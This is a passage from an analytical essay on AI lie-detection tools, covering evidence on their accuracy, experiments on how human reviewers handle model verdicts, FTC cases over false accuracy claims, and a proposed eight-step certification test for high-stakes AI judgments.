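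Some officials also argue that they have nothing better. In Federal News Network's *Why agencies still use polygraphs and what a recent failure means* (2026), an interviewee said the United States is "stuck with" the polygraph until a better tool arrives, and expected AI to provide one. But agencies can use it less. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Energy Dept Will Significantly Reduce Polygraph Testing*, the US Energy Department stopped using it to screen applicants and staff without a specific reason, but kept it for some other cases.

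Other departments have been moving in the opposite direction. In 2025 the FBI confirmed that it was using polygraphs to look for people who leaked to the press. In September 2026 The New York Times reported that the Pentagon had tested about 50 officers on the Joint Staff over leaks about weapons stockpiles. CBS News' *Top military officials faced polygraphs over leaks of sensitive information* reported that those tested included some of the country's highest-ranking officers.

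Suppose one of those 50 officers was the leaker, and the polygraph had the 88% sensitivity and 16% false positive rate that Honts and colleagues calculated but called suspect. The test would probably catch the leaker, but about eight innocent officers would fail too. The results might still help investigators decide whose phone records to check first, but they would be a terrible basis for ending someone's career.

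### Lawyers, employers and lenders

TruthOrLie is an app for lawyers who question witnesses before trial. It analyzes the witness's face, voice and speech patterns, live or on video, and displays up to four bars with the word "lie". Bloomberg Government's *AI Can Tell if You're Lying, App Marketed to Lawyers Contends* (2025) reports that its founder, Michael Breyer, claims the app's accuracy is "constantly over 70%".

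The company's evidence comes from its own testing. It trained the software on videos of people known to have lied, and its demonstration uses famous denials, such as the baseball player Alex Rodriguez's claim that he had never used performance-enhancing drugs, which he later admitted was false. Clips of known liars can't be used to measure how often the app flags honest people, and any clip that was also in the training data doesn't test the app at all. The company would need to publish separate results for true and false answers from witnesses who weren't in the training data.

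Even if the 70% figure is right, most flags could be wrong. Suppose a witness gives 100 answers, 10 of them false, and the app is right 70% of the time about both kinds. It will flag 7 false answers and 27 true ones. Breyer suggests using a flag only as a reason to ask more questions, such as whether the witness ever had lunch with a board member they claim to barely know. An unnecessary question does little harm, so this use is much more defensible than showing the score to a judge. But a lawyer who trusts the app may drop a good line of questioning because the app showed no bars.

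Lawyers have a professional duty to understand the technology they use, including how it can go wrong. Jonathan Sherman, a lawyer who has used TruthOrLie to prepare witnesses, said he would tell the other side about the app and offer to let them use it too. Another problem is that witnesses prepared with the app could practise until it stopped flagging them.

NextPhase.ai already uses the app outside law, to evaluate people in job interviews, though the company's head says he doesn't rely on it completely. This looks legally risky in the United States, because an employer would struggle to deny that the word "lie" is an opinion about honesty.

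EyeDetect has also been used in hiring. By 2018, police departments in Salt Lake City and Columbus, Georgia, had screened applicants with it. Its maker said companies including McDonald's and FedEx had used it in Panama and Guatemala. Charles Honts, who sat on the maker's advisory board, told MIT Technology Review in 2020 that he didn't use the test and would be reluctant to use it in the field until others had replicated the results.

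Neuro-ID, which scores online applicants by their typing and mouse movements, has at least compared its scores with later outcomes. In a company case study of 20,000 applications to an online shop, fewer than half of the applicants with the lowest scores were fraudulent. Among those scoring 20 to 30 out of 100, only 10% were a fraud risk. The company recommends combining the score with other information, which is sensible because rejecting everyone who scored 20 to 30 would turn away nine honest customers for each risky one.

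Wexler, a London company, sells lawyers a different kind of tool, software that compares a witness's answers with the documents in the case and points out possible contradictions. It will also make mistakes, but the lawyer can check its findings against the documents.

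## Whether human reviewers correct the machine's errors

The EU's AI Act relies on people to catch a high-risk system's mistakes, while Justice Thomas feared in *Scheffer* that jurors would defer to a lie detector. Such deference is a form of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. Experiments in which people judge statements with a model's help don't fully support either view. Many people ignore the model, but about as readily when it is right as when it is wrong.

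### Reviewers who could overrule the model

For *How human judgment impairs automated deception detection performance*, Kleinberg and Verschuere (2020) collected 1,640 statements about plans for the coming week. Some writers described their own plans, and others pretended that a stranger's plan was theirs. A model trained on 80% of the statements correctly classified 69% of the rest.

The researchers then recruited 586 people to rate the test statements on a slider from 0 (certainly truthful) to 100 (certainly deceptive). One group never saw the model's score. A second group started from the score and could move the slider anywhere, while a third could move it by at most 10 points.

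| Who decided | Accuracy | Lies flagged | True statements flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 69% | 76% | 40% |
| People alone | 50% | 24% | 22% |
| People free to overrule the model | 51% | 25% | 24% |
| People limited to 10 points | 67% | 60% | 26% |

People who were free to overrule the model did no better than people who never saw its score. The 10-point limit preserved most of the model's accuracy, but only because it stopped people from reversing most of the model's verdicts. People also failed to improve on the model in the cases where its scores were least certain, where a second opinion should help most.

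The free reviewers wrongly accused fewer people, which an agency might count as a success, but they also caught far fewer liars. Suppose the same rates held for 10,000 travellers, 100 of them lying. Review would cut the number of truthful people flagged from 3,960 to 2,376 and raise overall accuracy from 60% to 75%, but it would cut the number of liars flagged from 76 to 25. Only about 1% of the people still flagged would be lying, which is no better than picking travellers at random.

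### People who ask for a verdict

von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024), in *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, tested what happens when people can choose whether to consult a model. Theirs was about 67% accurate on statements about weekend plans. It flagged 81% of the lies but also 47% of the true statements.

Each of 2,040 Americans judged one statement, knowing that half of all the statements were lies. They earned 50p for a correct answer, and accusing a writer of lying could cost that writer a bonus. The researchers divided them into four groups of 510:

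- The first group judged without the model. They accused 19% of writers and were right 46% of the time.
- Everyone in the second group saw the model's verdict. Accusations rose to 30% and accuracy to 56%, which was better than people alone but worse than the model.
- The third group could buy the verdict for 5p, and 31% did. These buyers accused 58% of writers, and 85% of those whom the model called liars. People who didn't buy accused 20%.
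- The fourth group could ask to buy the verdict but never received it.

The fourth group helps to show whether suspicious people are more likely to want a lie detector. Those who asked for a verdict accused 28% of writers, while those who didn't ask accused 21%, a difference that could be due to chance. Seeing the verdict therefore seems to explain most of the rise in accusations among buyers.

When everyone saw the machine's verdict, the share of liars accused rose from 16% to 37%, while the share of truthful writers accused barely changed, from 23% to 24%. The third group, who could choose whether to see it, accused 33% of liars and 31% of truthful writers overall. The difference between 24% and 31% may partly be chance, but it is a reason for caution about letting officers choose when to run the tool.

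### Resistance to confident accusations

In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, a December 2025 paper, Loconte and colleagues asked 373 people to judge ten statements each about events such as car accidents and hospital stays. A fictitious model gave a verdict on each statement. The researchers varied the confidence it showed on a slider and whether participants learned it was 54% or 89% accurate.

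People followed the more accurate model more closely, but they resisted "lie" verdicts from both models. On a 100-point scale, they moved these verdicts towards "truthful" by an average of 17 points with the accurate model and 22 with the poor one. They moved "truthful" verdicts towards "lie" by only 3 and 8 points, respectively. They departed furthest from the model when its confidence in a "lie" verdict was highest. Loconte and colleagues suggest that people overestimate their own ability to spot lies and are reluctant to make a false accusation.

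Part of this pattern may be arithmetic, because someone who ignored the model and always answered "probably truthful" would end up further from a confident accusation than from a hesitant one. The researchers also assigned the confidence levels at random, so a confident verdict was no more likely to be correct than a hesitant one. Ignoring confidence would reduce accuracy more with a real model whose confident verdicts were more reliable.

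The results on accuracy don't have this problem. People using the accurate model achieved an area under the ROC curve of 0.76, compared with 0.90 for the model alone. People using the poor model achieved 0.57, compared with 0.54 for that model alone, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Why trusting more or less doesn't help

The buyers in the 2024 experiment followed the model 88% of the time, while Kleinberg and Verschuere's reviewers, who were free to overrule their model, reversed more than half of its verdicts. Review may have added nothing to accuracy in either case, because it helps only when reviewers correct more errors than they introduce.

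If the model is right with probability *a*, and reviewers overrule a share *c* of its correct verdicts and a share *w* of its wrong ones, the final accuracy is *a*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *a*)*w*. Review improves accuracy only if *w*/*c* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*). If the model is right 69% of the time, reviewers must be at least 2.2 times as likely to overrule a wrong verdict as a correct one. If it is right 89% of the time, they must be about 8 times as likely.

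The published counts make it possible to calculate these rates for three of the groups.

| Group | Correct verdicts overruled | Wrong verdicts overruled | Ratio | Ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kleinberg and Verschuere, free to overrule | 53% | 54% | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| Kleinberg and Verschuere, 10-point limit | 13% | 23% | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| von Schenk and colleagues, everyone saw the verdict | 40% | 49% | 1.2 | 2.0 |

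A reviewer who accepts every verdict relies on the model too much, and one who reverses verdicts at random relies on it too little, but neither is telling its correct verdicts from its wrong ones. The 1.8 in the table isn't strong evidence that people can do this, because the 10-point limit let them reverse only verdicts near the cutoff, where the model made more mistakes anyway.

Better models also make the reviewer's job harder, because more of the verdicts a reviewer could overturn are correct. Loconte and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis which found that people and AI tend to work well together on tasks that people do better alone, but that adding people tends to worsen results on tasks that the AI does better. Judging a stranger's honesty from a short text seems to be a task that the AI does better.

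People may also fail on the same cases as the model. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024) used transcripts of a television game in which three contestants claim to be the same person and two are lying. On a set of five transcripts where GPT-4 was right only once, people picked the real person 28% of the time, which is worse than guessing. On two other sets, where GPT-4 was right two or three times out of five, people were right 41% and 37% of the time. The sets are small, but they suggest that a reviewer may be least useful when the model is wrong.

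### Timing, stated accuracy and explanations

People use an algorithm's advice more when they see it earlier. In *Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback*, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2025) showed people clips from *Golden Balls*, a British game show in which contestants promise to split a prize and then may steal it. An algorithm flagged a few contestants as very likely to steal or very likely to split, and three in four flags were correct. For the contestants flagged as likely to steal, viewers were right 61% of the time if they saw the flag before the clip, 47% if they saw it afterwards, and 41% if they saw no flag.

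Serra-Garcia and Gneezy attribute the difference to confirmation bias, in which people look for evidence that supports whatever they learned first. If an agency shows caseworkers the score first, they may interpret the whole file in light of the score, but if it shows the score last, they may disregard it. Even the viewers who saw the flags first were right only about 64% of the time on flagged clips, and they would have done better by following every flag.

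Telling people how accurate an AI tool is can protect them from a bad one. When Bhattacharya and colleagues hid the accuracy of their AI advisers, people switched to the AI's answer about equally often whether it was right 20%, 40% or 60% of the time. On average, they assumed it was right about 60% of the time. The least accurate adviser left people less accurate than they had been alone. Disclosing its accuracy cut switching from 22% to 14% and prevented this loss of accuracy.

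In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) found, less encouragingly, that people judging hotel reviews trusted a model more when they saw any accuracy figure, even a poor one. The wording may matter, because frequencies such as "5 out of 10" helped people interpret the figures, and Bhattacharya and colleagues had told participants that their worst adviser got "one of the five" right.

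In Lai and Tan's experiment, explaining the model's verdict by highlighting the words that influenced it raised people's accuracy only slightly when the verdict itself was hidden. Seeing the verdict raised accuracy by about 21% in relative terms, and by about 46% when people also learned that the model was right 87% of the time. This is good evidence that advice can help people who would otherwise be guessing, although the participants were still less accurate than the model.

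### Do jurors defer to a machine?

McCabe, Castel and Rhodes (2010), in *The influence of FMRI lie detection evidence on juror decision-making*, gave 330 potential jurors a written summary of a criminal trial. In some versions, a polygraph, an fMRI brain scan or thermal imaging of the face indicated that the defendant was lying when he denied the crime. The brain scan led to more guilty verdicts than either of the other tests or no lie-detector evidence. But when cross-examination challenged the scan's validity, guilty verdicts fell to the same level as without lie-detector evidence.

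A rise in guilty verdicts doesn't by itself prove that jurors gave the test too much weight, because a reasonably accurate test should affect their judgment. The error rates in Kozel's 2009 brain-scan study imply a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, compared with about 5.5 for the pooled polygraph figures from Honts and colleagues. Both estimates are unreliable, but on these figures jurors have no reason to trust the scan more than the polygraph.

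Brain images don't always have this effect. In four experiments reported in *Neuroimages as evidence in a mens rea defense* (2011), adding pictures of a defendant's brain to an expert's spoken neuroscience testimony had no further effect on mock jurors. The experiments concerned a defendant's mental state, not lie detection, so they don't contradict McCabe's result, but they suggest that the expert's claim may matter more than the picture.

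The success of cross-examination supports Justice Kennedy's confidence in jurors, but the evidence is limited. The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, notes that McCabe's team used students and written summaries instead of a real trial. The students also decided alone. When mock jurors deliberated in *The Influence of fMRI Lie Detection Evidence on Jury Decision Making*, group verdicts differed from individual ones. A defence lawyer in a real case may also lack the money for an expert, or the test data needed to challenge the tool.

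### Trained officers and real cases

None of the three experiments with lie-detection models tested trained officers whose decisions could send someone to prison or back to persecution. Kleinberg and Verschuere paid small bonuses for correct answers, as did von Schenk's team, but Loconte's team paid none. The reviewers couldn't ask questions or request documents. Professional experience alone may not help much, since police officers are usually poor at spotting lies, but access to evidence could.

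Professionals may also be more deferential than these volunteers. Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, describes an experiment in which teachers were more likely to accept an unfairly harsh grade if they believed it came from AI. Like these teachers, a border guard is a busy professional who must approve or reject a machine's judgment of someone else, although grading is a different task from lie detection.

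With repeated use, reviewers might learn where the tool fails, or they might stop checking it. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy told some viewers, who had no advice from the algorithm, the correct answer after each of 20 clips, and this didn't improve their accuracy. An officer would usually have even less chance to learn, because nobody finds out whether most travellers told the truth.

The experiments also used roughly equal numbers of lies and truths, which makes reluctance to accuse look like a mistake. At a border where one traveller in a hundred lies, an officer who rejected nearly every accusation from a model with 67% accuracy would usually be right.

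### What an oversight rule would need

A useful rule would give reviewers evidence that the model hasn't already used. Kleinberg and Verschuere give the example of a traveller who plans to take the London Underground from Stansted Airport, which has no Underground station. A reviewer who knows London can spot the problem, but someone rereading a stranger's plan to attend a wedding usually has nothing to check. For an asylum claim, the reviewer might need country reports, documents and the chance to ask the applicant about an apparent contradiction.

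Reviewers also need to be free in practice to ignore the score. If an officer must write a justification for overruling the machine but not for agreeing with it, agreeing is easier. An agency could instead require officers to support every adverse decision with a reason that doesn't depend on the score. It could also have them record a provisional view before seeing the score, although the *Golden Balls* results suggest that they would then rely on it less.

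Finally, the agency should record how often reviewers overrule the tool, separately for "lie" and "truthful" verdicts. A low rate could mean that the tool is excellent or that nobody is checking it. A high rate doesn't prove careful review either, since Kleinberg and Verschuere's reviewers, when free to overrule the tool, did so in more than half of cases without improving accuracy. The agency therefore also needs cases with known answers to compare how often reviewers overrule correct verdicts and wrong ones. Until it has that comparison, it shouldn't count human review as a reason to accept a less accurate tool.

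## How to set a certification test for a high-stakes AI judgment

EU law will let the makers of most police and border lie detectors check their own products, and American regulators mostly act after a product is on sale. A certification test would require an independent check before sale. The procedure proposed here has eight steps, each designed to address a past failure of lie detection. It would also suit other AI systems that judge people on something hard to verify, such as whether a claimant's pain is real.

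### How a regulator treats false accuracy claims now

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that advertise AI tools without evidence that they work. Workado sold a program for telling whether a person or an AI had written a text, and claimed it was more than 98% accurate on all types of text. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), the model was trained to classify only academic writing, while Workado's customers submitted marketing material. The model correctly classified about 53% of non-academic text.

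IntelliVision sold facial recognition software for home security systems and claimed that it had one of the highest accuracy rates on the market and "zero gender or racial bias". In a statement published with the FTC's *IntelliVision Technologies Corp.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024), Commissioner Andrew Ferguson wrote that the software was not among the hundred best algorithms that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had tested. Its error rates also differed substantially by sex and race. The FTC alleged that IntelliVision had trained the software on images of about 100,000 people, not the millions it advertised.

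Both companies settled. They may no longer make such claims without reliable evidence, and IntelliVision must keep records of its tests, including any results that contradict its claims. Each violation of an order like this can cost a company up to $51,744. DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) counts 13 FTC cases over misleading AI claims between 2024 and May 2026, and seven of the latest eight concerned claims made to other businesses. A vendor that sells lie detectors to insurers or employers could therefore face a similar case.

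The FTC usually steps in after customers have bought the product, and these orders require only that a company's claims match its evidence. A vendor could comply by truthfully advertising its lie detector as 60% accurate, and someone else would have to decide whether that is good enough for judging a suspect or an asylum seeker.

### Valid in principle and validly applied

In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) reviewed the methods that forensic examiners use to link fingerprints, bullets and bitemarks to their sources, and distinguished two kinds of validity. A method has "foundational validity" if studies show that it gives consistent and accurate results, with measured error rates that suit its intended use. It has "validity as applied" if the examiner used it properly in a particular case and didn't overstate the result. PCAST matched the first to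 Rule 702(c) of the Federal Rules of Evidence and the second to Rule 702(d).

A certificate can establish only how well a program performed in testing. Police might run a well-tested program on a badly translated transcript, and the certificate would not reveal the mistake. A court would also need the records of that run, much as New Mexico's Rule 11-707 requires a recording of a polygraph examination.

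PCAST insisted that only tests on samples with known answers can show how often a method is wrong. Experience, training, accreditation and a good record in real cases are no substitute. A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit testified that the bureau's error rate was one in 11 million, because it knew of one mistake in 11 million identifications. This assumed that every mistake had been discovered.

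#### The practitioners' reply

Many forensic practitioners objected to the review. The OSAC Firearms and Toolmarks Subcommittee's *Response to the PCAST Call for Additional References* defended studies that PCAST had set aside because it could not calculate a false positive rate from them. The US Department of Justice argued in January 2021 that there is no single correct way to validate a method and that no single error rate applies to every laboratory, examiner and case. It added that studies leave out safeguards such as a check by a second examiner, and that the best protection against a false accusation is the chance to retest the evidence. It also pointed out that most firearms studies had found false positive rates of about 1% or less.

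PCAST had already answered some of this in an addendum (PCAST, 2017). It noted that none of the organisations that thought a method could be validated without testing it had identified an alternative to testing. The Justice Department had also told PCAST in December 2016 that it had no further studies to offer. Some firearms studies were much too easy because the correct gun was always among the options. Studies with this design had underestimated the rates of false positives and inconclusive results by more than 100-fold. In 2021, scientists joined a call for the department to retract its statement (Innocence Project, *Scientists Join the Call to Retract Flawed Department of Justice Statement*, 2021).

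The department was right that one study's error rate doesn't fit every case, but this is a reason to make certificates narrow. Its safeguards would help less with lie detection than with bullet comparison. A second laboratory can examine the same bullet again, whereas rerunning a program on the same statement will often repeat the error. Human reviewers have also been poor at spotting a model's mistakes. If an agency plans to rely on reviewers, the tester should measure the accuracy of the tool and the reviewers together.

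PCAST allowed researchers to validate objective methods, such as simple DNA analysis, one step at a time. For methods that depend on an examiner's judgment, it required "black-box" studies, in which researchers give many examiners problems with known answers and count the mistakes. A certifier should test an AI model as a black box too. The model is automated, so it could qualify as objective, but nobody can check separately whether each calculation inside a neural network is a correct step towards detecting a lie.

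### 1. Fix the claim and the setting

The maker first states in writing what the tool does, for whom and under what conditions. For example, the claim might be that the tool flags at least 70% of false answers and at most 1% of true ones when adults answer questions in Spanish at an airport desk. The claim should also state what officials may do with a flag, because an error rate that is acceptable when a flag leads to two more questions may be too high when it leads to a refusal of entry.

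This step is meant to stop people from applying an accuracy figure from one setting to another. Semrau's expert relied on brain scans of younger volunteers who had told trivial lies, and much text-based lie detection software was trained on hotel reviews. Workado's claim of 98% accuracy failed for the same reason.

The tester should also decide how to analyse the results before seeing any of them. Otherwise the maker can explain away a bad result and try again, as Semrau's expert did when he blamed a failed scan on tiredness.

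### 2. Require ground truth independent of the tool

The tester must know who lied without relying on the tool's result or on anything the result could have influenced. Polygraph field studies didn't meet this requirement when they used confessions that examiners obtained after a failed test. The courtroom videos didn't meet it either, because a verdict doesn't show that a particular clip contains a lie. The Oklahoma jail study did much better by checking the men's answers against urine tests.

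If the tester can use only volunteers whom researchers told to lie, the certificate should be limited to that kind of lie. If there is no good way to establish who lied in a given setting, the tester should refuse to certify the tool for it. Some tools could then never qualify, and their makers will object, but nobody, including the makers, would know whether those tools work.

### 3. Test on independent data, through an independent body

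The tester collects new cases from people and places not in the training data, keeps the cases secret, and runs the tool on them. The people need to be new because software can learn to recognise individuals, as iBorderCtrl's apparently did. The tester should also be independent of the maker, since most of the evidence for EyeDetect comes from its developers.

PCAST wanted people with no stake in the outcome to conduct or oversee validation studies. It gave the example of drug trials, which companies pay for but independent researchers carry out. A certifier should go further, because a laboratory hoping for repeat business has a reason to please the maker. Makers could pay a fixed fee to the regulator, which would choose the laboratory.

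NIST's work on facial recognition shows that a public body can test commercial algorithms. Its results made it easy to check IntelliVision's claim to be among the best. There appears to be no equivalent programme for lie detectors.

PCAST also wanted several studies by separate groups, with data that other scientists could examine. But publishing the test cases immediately would let developers train their systems on them, so the tester should release each set only after retiring it.

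### 4. Report both error rates, for each group

A certificate should give sensitivity and the false positive rate separately. A single overall percentage would have made the voice-stress programs in the jail study look good. The certificate should also give both rates for each major group, because overall figures can hide biases like the one between men and women in the courtroom videos.

A certificate should report error rates for each group instead of promising "zero bias" the way IntelliVision did. Ferguson wrote that equal error rates are only one possible meaning of "unbiased", and that the FTC did not choose a meaning in its case against the company. A certifier can publish the rates without choosing one either, but someone must still decide how large a difference between groups is acceptable. For a lie detector, the groups should include speakers of different languages and people whose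 disabilities affect their speech or gaze.

The tester should calculate error rates from the conclusive results only and report how many results were inconclusive. PCAST described a hypothetical method that produces 990 inconclusive results, 10 false positives and no correct answers in 1,000 tests. If all 1,000 tests are counted, its false positive rate is 1%, even though every conclusive result is wrong.

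#### How many people to test

Suppose the maker claims a false positive rate below 1%. If the true rate were exactly 1%, the chance of testing *n* truthful people without an error would be 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at 299 people. So testing about 300 truthful people without an error is enough to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%.

Smaller tests leave much more uncertainty about how often a method errs. PCAST calculated that a method with no errors in 100 trials could still have a true error rate of up to 3%, and one with no errors in 10 trials could have a rate of up to 26%.

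The required number grows quickly once errors occur:

| False positives in the test | Truthful people needed to show a rate below 1% | Share flagged in the test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 0% |
| 1 | 473 | 0.21% |
| 2 | 628 | 0.32% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 0.48% |
| 10 | 1,693 | 0.59% |

The tester must choose the number of people in advance, because otherwise a maker could keep adding people until its tool passed by chance. A small test is also risky for a maker with a good product. A tool with an actual false positive rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 people without an error, but about a 77% chance of passing a test of 1,693 people that allows up to 10 errors.

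Reporting separate results for each group multiplies the number of people the test needs. Six groups of 299 require 1,794 truthful people, and even a tool that wrongly flags one truthful person in 1,000 has only a 17% chance of making no errors in any group. The maker would probably need a larger test that allows a few errors.

Each test case must also come from a different person. Collecting many data points from each volunteer, as the iBorderCtrl team did, can't make up for a shortage of volunteers. Even a system that correctly classified all 20 truthful people in a test could still have a false positive rate of 14%.

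A tool that never flags anyone would pass all these tests, so the tester also needs to test on liars. If the tool flags 90 of 100 liars, the tester can be 95% confident that its sensitivity is at least about 84%.

### 5. Set the threshold from the cost of each error

Choosing a cutoff is a policy decision, though agencies that used the polygraph often didn't treat it as one. An agency should decide how bad each kind of error is and choose the cutoff whose errors do the least total harm.

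The same reasoning shows whether the tool is worth using. Acting on its flags is better than ignoring them only if

sensitivity ÷ false positive rate > (truthful people ÷ liars) × (cost of a false flag ÷ cost of a missed lie).

Suppose one insurance claim in ten is false, and wrongly rejecting an honest claim is twice as bad as paying a false one. The share of false claims flagged, divided by the share of honest claims flagged, must then exceed 9 × 2, or 18. Text software with the average accuracy of 74.4% has a ratio of only 2.9, so an insurer that rejected every flagged claim would do better without it. If a flag led only to a short phone call, a false flag might be only a tenth as bad as a missed lie. The ratio would then need to exceed only 0.9, and the same software could be useful.

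If even a stricter cutoff doesn't raise the ratio enough, the agency shouldn't use the tool for that purpose.

Any cutoff implies a comparison of the harms from each kind of error, though putting numbers on them is uncomfortable, especially when one error could send a refugee back to persecution. An agency or legislature that answers to the public should make that comparison openly instead of accepting the vendor's default. It should choose the cutoff on separate data before the final test, because a cutoff chosen on the test cases will look better than it is.

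### 6. Freeze the version

Accuracy figures apply only to the version tested. Afroze, in *Governing Algorithmic Evidence*, warns that researchers may validate one version of a forensic system while police use another, and argues that courts should know which version produced the evidence. Updates can be frequent. Baker and Hobart (2025), in *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence*, report that by some accounts Google adjusts its search algorithms 500 to 600 times a year.

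The certificate should cover a fixed combination of model, cutoff, instructions, sensors and question script. A vendor that builds its product on another company's chatbot would need access to a version that the company won't change. Security fixes are sometimes unavoidable, so the tester can keep some secret cases and rerun them after each fix. If the results change, the tool needs a new test. This will delay some improvements, but an untested update could make the tool worse.

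### 7. Monitor the tool in use

The US airport programme had run for years before auditors recommended limiting its funding. Monitoring should reveal problems much earlier. Afroze notes that the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to monitor their performance and report serious incidents, and requires organisations that use the systems to help the makers do so.

Incident reports will miss many errors because a liar who passes won't complain. An agency can look for these errors by inserting cases with known answers into the ordinary workload and by investigating a random sample of the people the tool passed. The investigators must not know what the tool decided, a safeguard that the American airport study lacked.

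The certifier should also decide beforehand what result would suspend the certificate, because an agency that has spent millions on a tool will be tempted to explain away a month of poor results.

### 8. Set an expiry date

Evidence about a lie detector can go out of date as people learn to beat the detector. The FTC's order against Workado addresses a related problem by requiring evidence to be sufficient in "timeliness" as well as quantity and quality.

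A certificate should lapse after a fixed period unless the tool passes a new test on new cases. This would prevent a vendor from relying indefinitely on an old laboratory study and avoid long exemptions like those the EU's AI Act gives older systems. No research establishes the right interval. Two years seems a reasonable starting point for text software, with an earlier test if monitoring shows a decline in performance.

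### Two tools at one airport

Suppose a border agency is considering two invented products. FaceGate compares a traveller's face with the passport photo. TrueTrip analyses travellers' spoken answers and flags those who seem to be lying. Each maker says its product flags at most 1% of honest travellers.

The products differ at the second step. To test FaceGate, the tester can photograph 2,000 volunteers and pair each face first with that person's passport and then with someone else's. The tester knows every answer and can make the task harder by choosing lookalikes, and a person's face barely changes when more is at stake.

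TrueTrip is much harder to test. The tester could tell volunteers to lie, as the iBorderCtrl researchers did, but the volunteers would have little to lose. A real traveller who claims to be staying for two weeks may secretly plan to stay for good, and no record of that intention exists. Even overstaying doesn't prove that the answer was a lie, because the traveller's plans may have changed.

Some answers can be checked, such as whether a traveller has anything to declare at customs. The tester could score everyone's answer and then search a random sample of bags, regardless of score. If one traveller in 100 were hiding something, finding 100 liars would take about 10,000 searches. The tester would also have to separate smugglers from people who had forgotten an item or misunderstood the rules. This would be expensive, but it would provide evidence from travellers with real reasons to lie.

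If TrueTrip flagged 70% of the smugglers and 1% of everyone else, it would flag 70 smugglers and 99 honest travellers among those 10,000 people. About 41% of the flagged travellers would be smuggling, which would easily justify searching their bags. TrueTrip could then deserve a certificate for customs questions in the languages tested. That certificate wouldn't support using it on an asylum seeker's account of persecution, because the agency usually has no comparable way to check whether the account is true.

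FaceGate is also easier to correct and monitor than TrueTrip. A traveller it wrongly rejects can show another document or give fingerprints, and the agency can send staff through with borrowed passports to see whether it catches them. An asylum seeker TrueTrip wrongly flagged could often do little more than repeat their account. The agency could test TrueTrip with actors during ordinary use, but they would lack a real liar's motives.

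### Would strict tests protect bad human judgment?

A vendor could object that nobody certifies border officers, although people are also poor at spotting lies. Requiring only the software to pass eight steps could keep the worse method in use.

A rough calculation supports the vendor. When Kleinberg and Verschuere's volunteers judged statements without a model, they flagged 24% of the lies and 22% of the true statements. Among 1,000 people, 100 of them lying, they would flag 24 liars and 198 truthful people. If a text program with the average accuracy of 74.4% had its cutoff set to also flag 198 truthful people, it would catch about 70 liars, under the simple model used earlier for ROC curves. The human and program figures come from different statements, but the gap is large.

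However, the volunteers had only a short text, while officials can ask questions and check documents. The agency needs to know whether the tool improves the decisions of officers who also have their usual evidence. It could find out by randomly assigning cases to officers with and without the tool, provided the agency can later establish the truth in those cases.

A certifier could use such a trial instead of a fixed limit on false positives. A tool would pass if officers who used it caught more liars without wrongly flagging more truthful people in any group. This would largely answer the vendor's objection, since an imperfect tool could qualify by improving on current practice. This approach seems reasonable where a flag leads only to further questions.

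A fixed limit is still justified where the flag itself can decide the outcome. Officers share some prejudices, but they don't all make the same mistakes, so a person one officer disbelieves may persuade another. If every desk uses the same model, a person whose ordinary way of speaking triggers a flag could fail at every desk.

Agencies should test their officers as well. PCAST designed its black-box studies for human experts, and praised an FBI study that tested 169 fingerprint examiners on 744 pairs of prints. A border agency could test officers on recorded interviews in which it knows who lied. If the officers did no better than chance, the agency should stop letting them reject people because of their manner, which requires no software.

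Some practitioners told PCAST that doctors also rely on experience where evidence is lacking. PCAST answered that doctors act with the patient's consent and for the patient's benefit. Neither is usually true of an official deciding whether to believe a suspect or an asylum seeker, so poor human judgment is a weak reason for using an untested machine.

An agency could collect the evidence that a strict certification test requires by running the tool on real interviews and keeping the scores sealed, so that no officer sees them. It could later compare the scores with whatever independent evidence emerges. Before running the tool, it should ask interviewees for permission and make clear that refusing won't affect their case.
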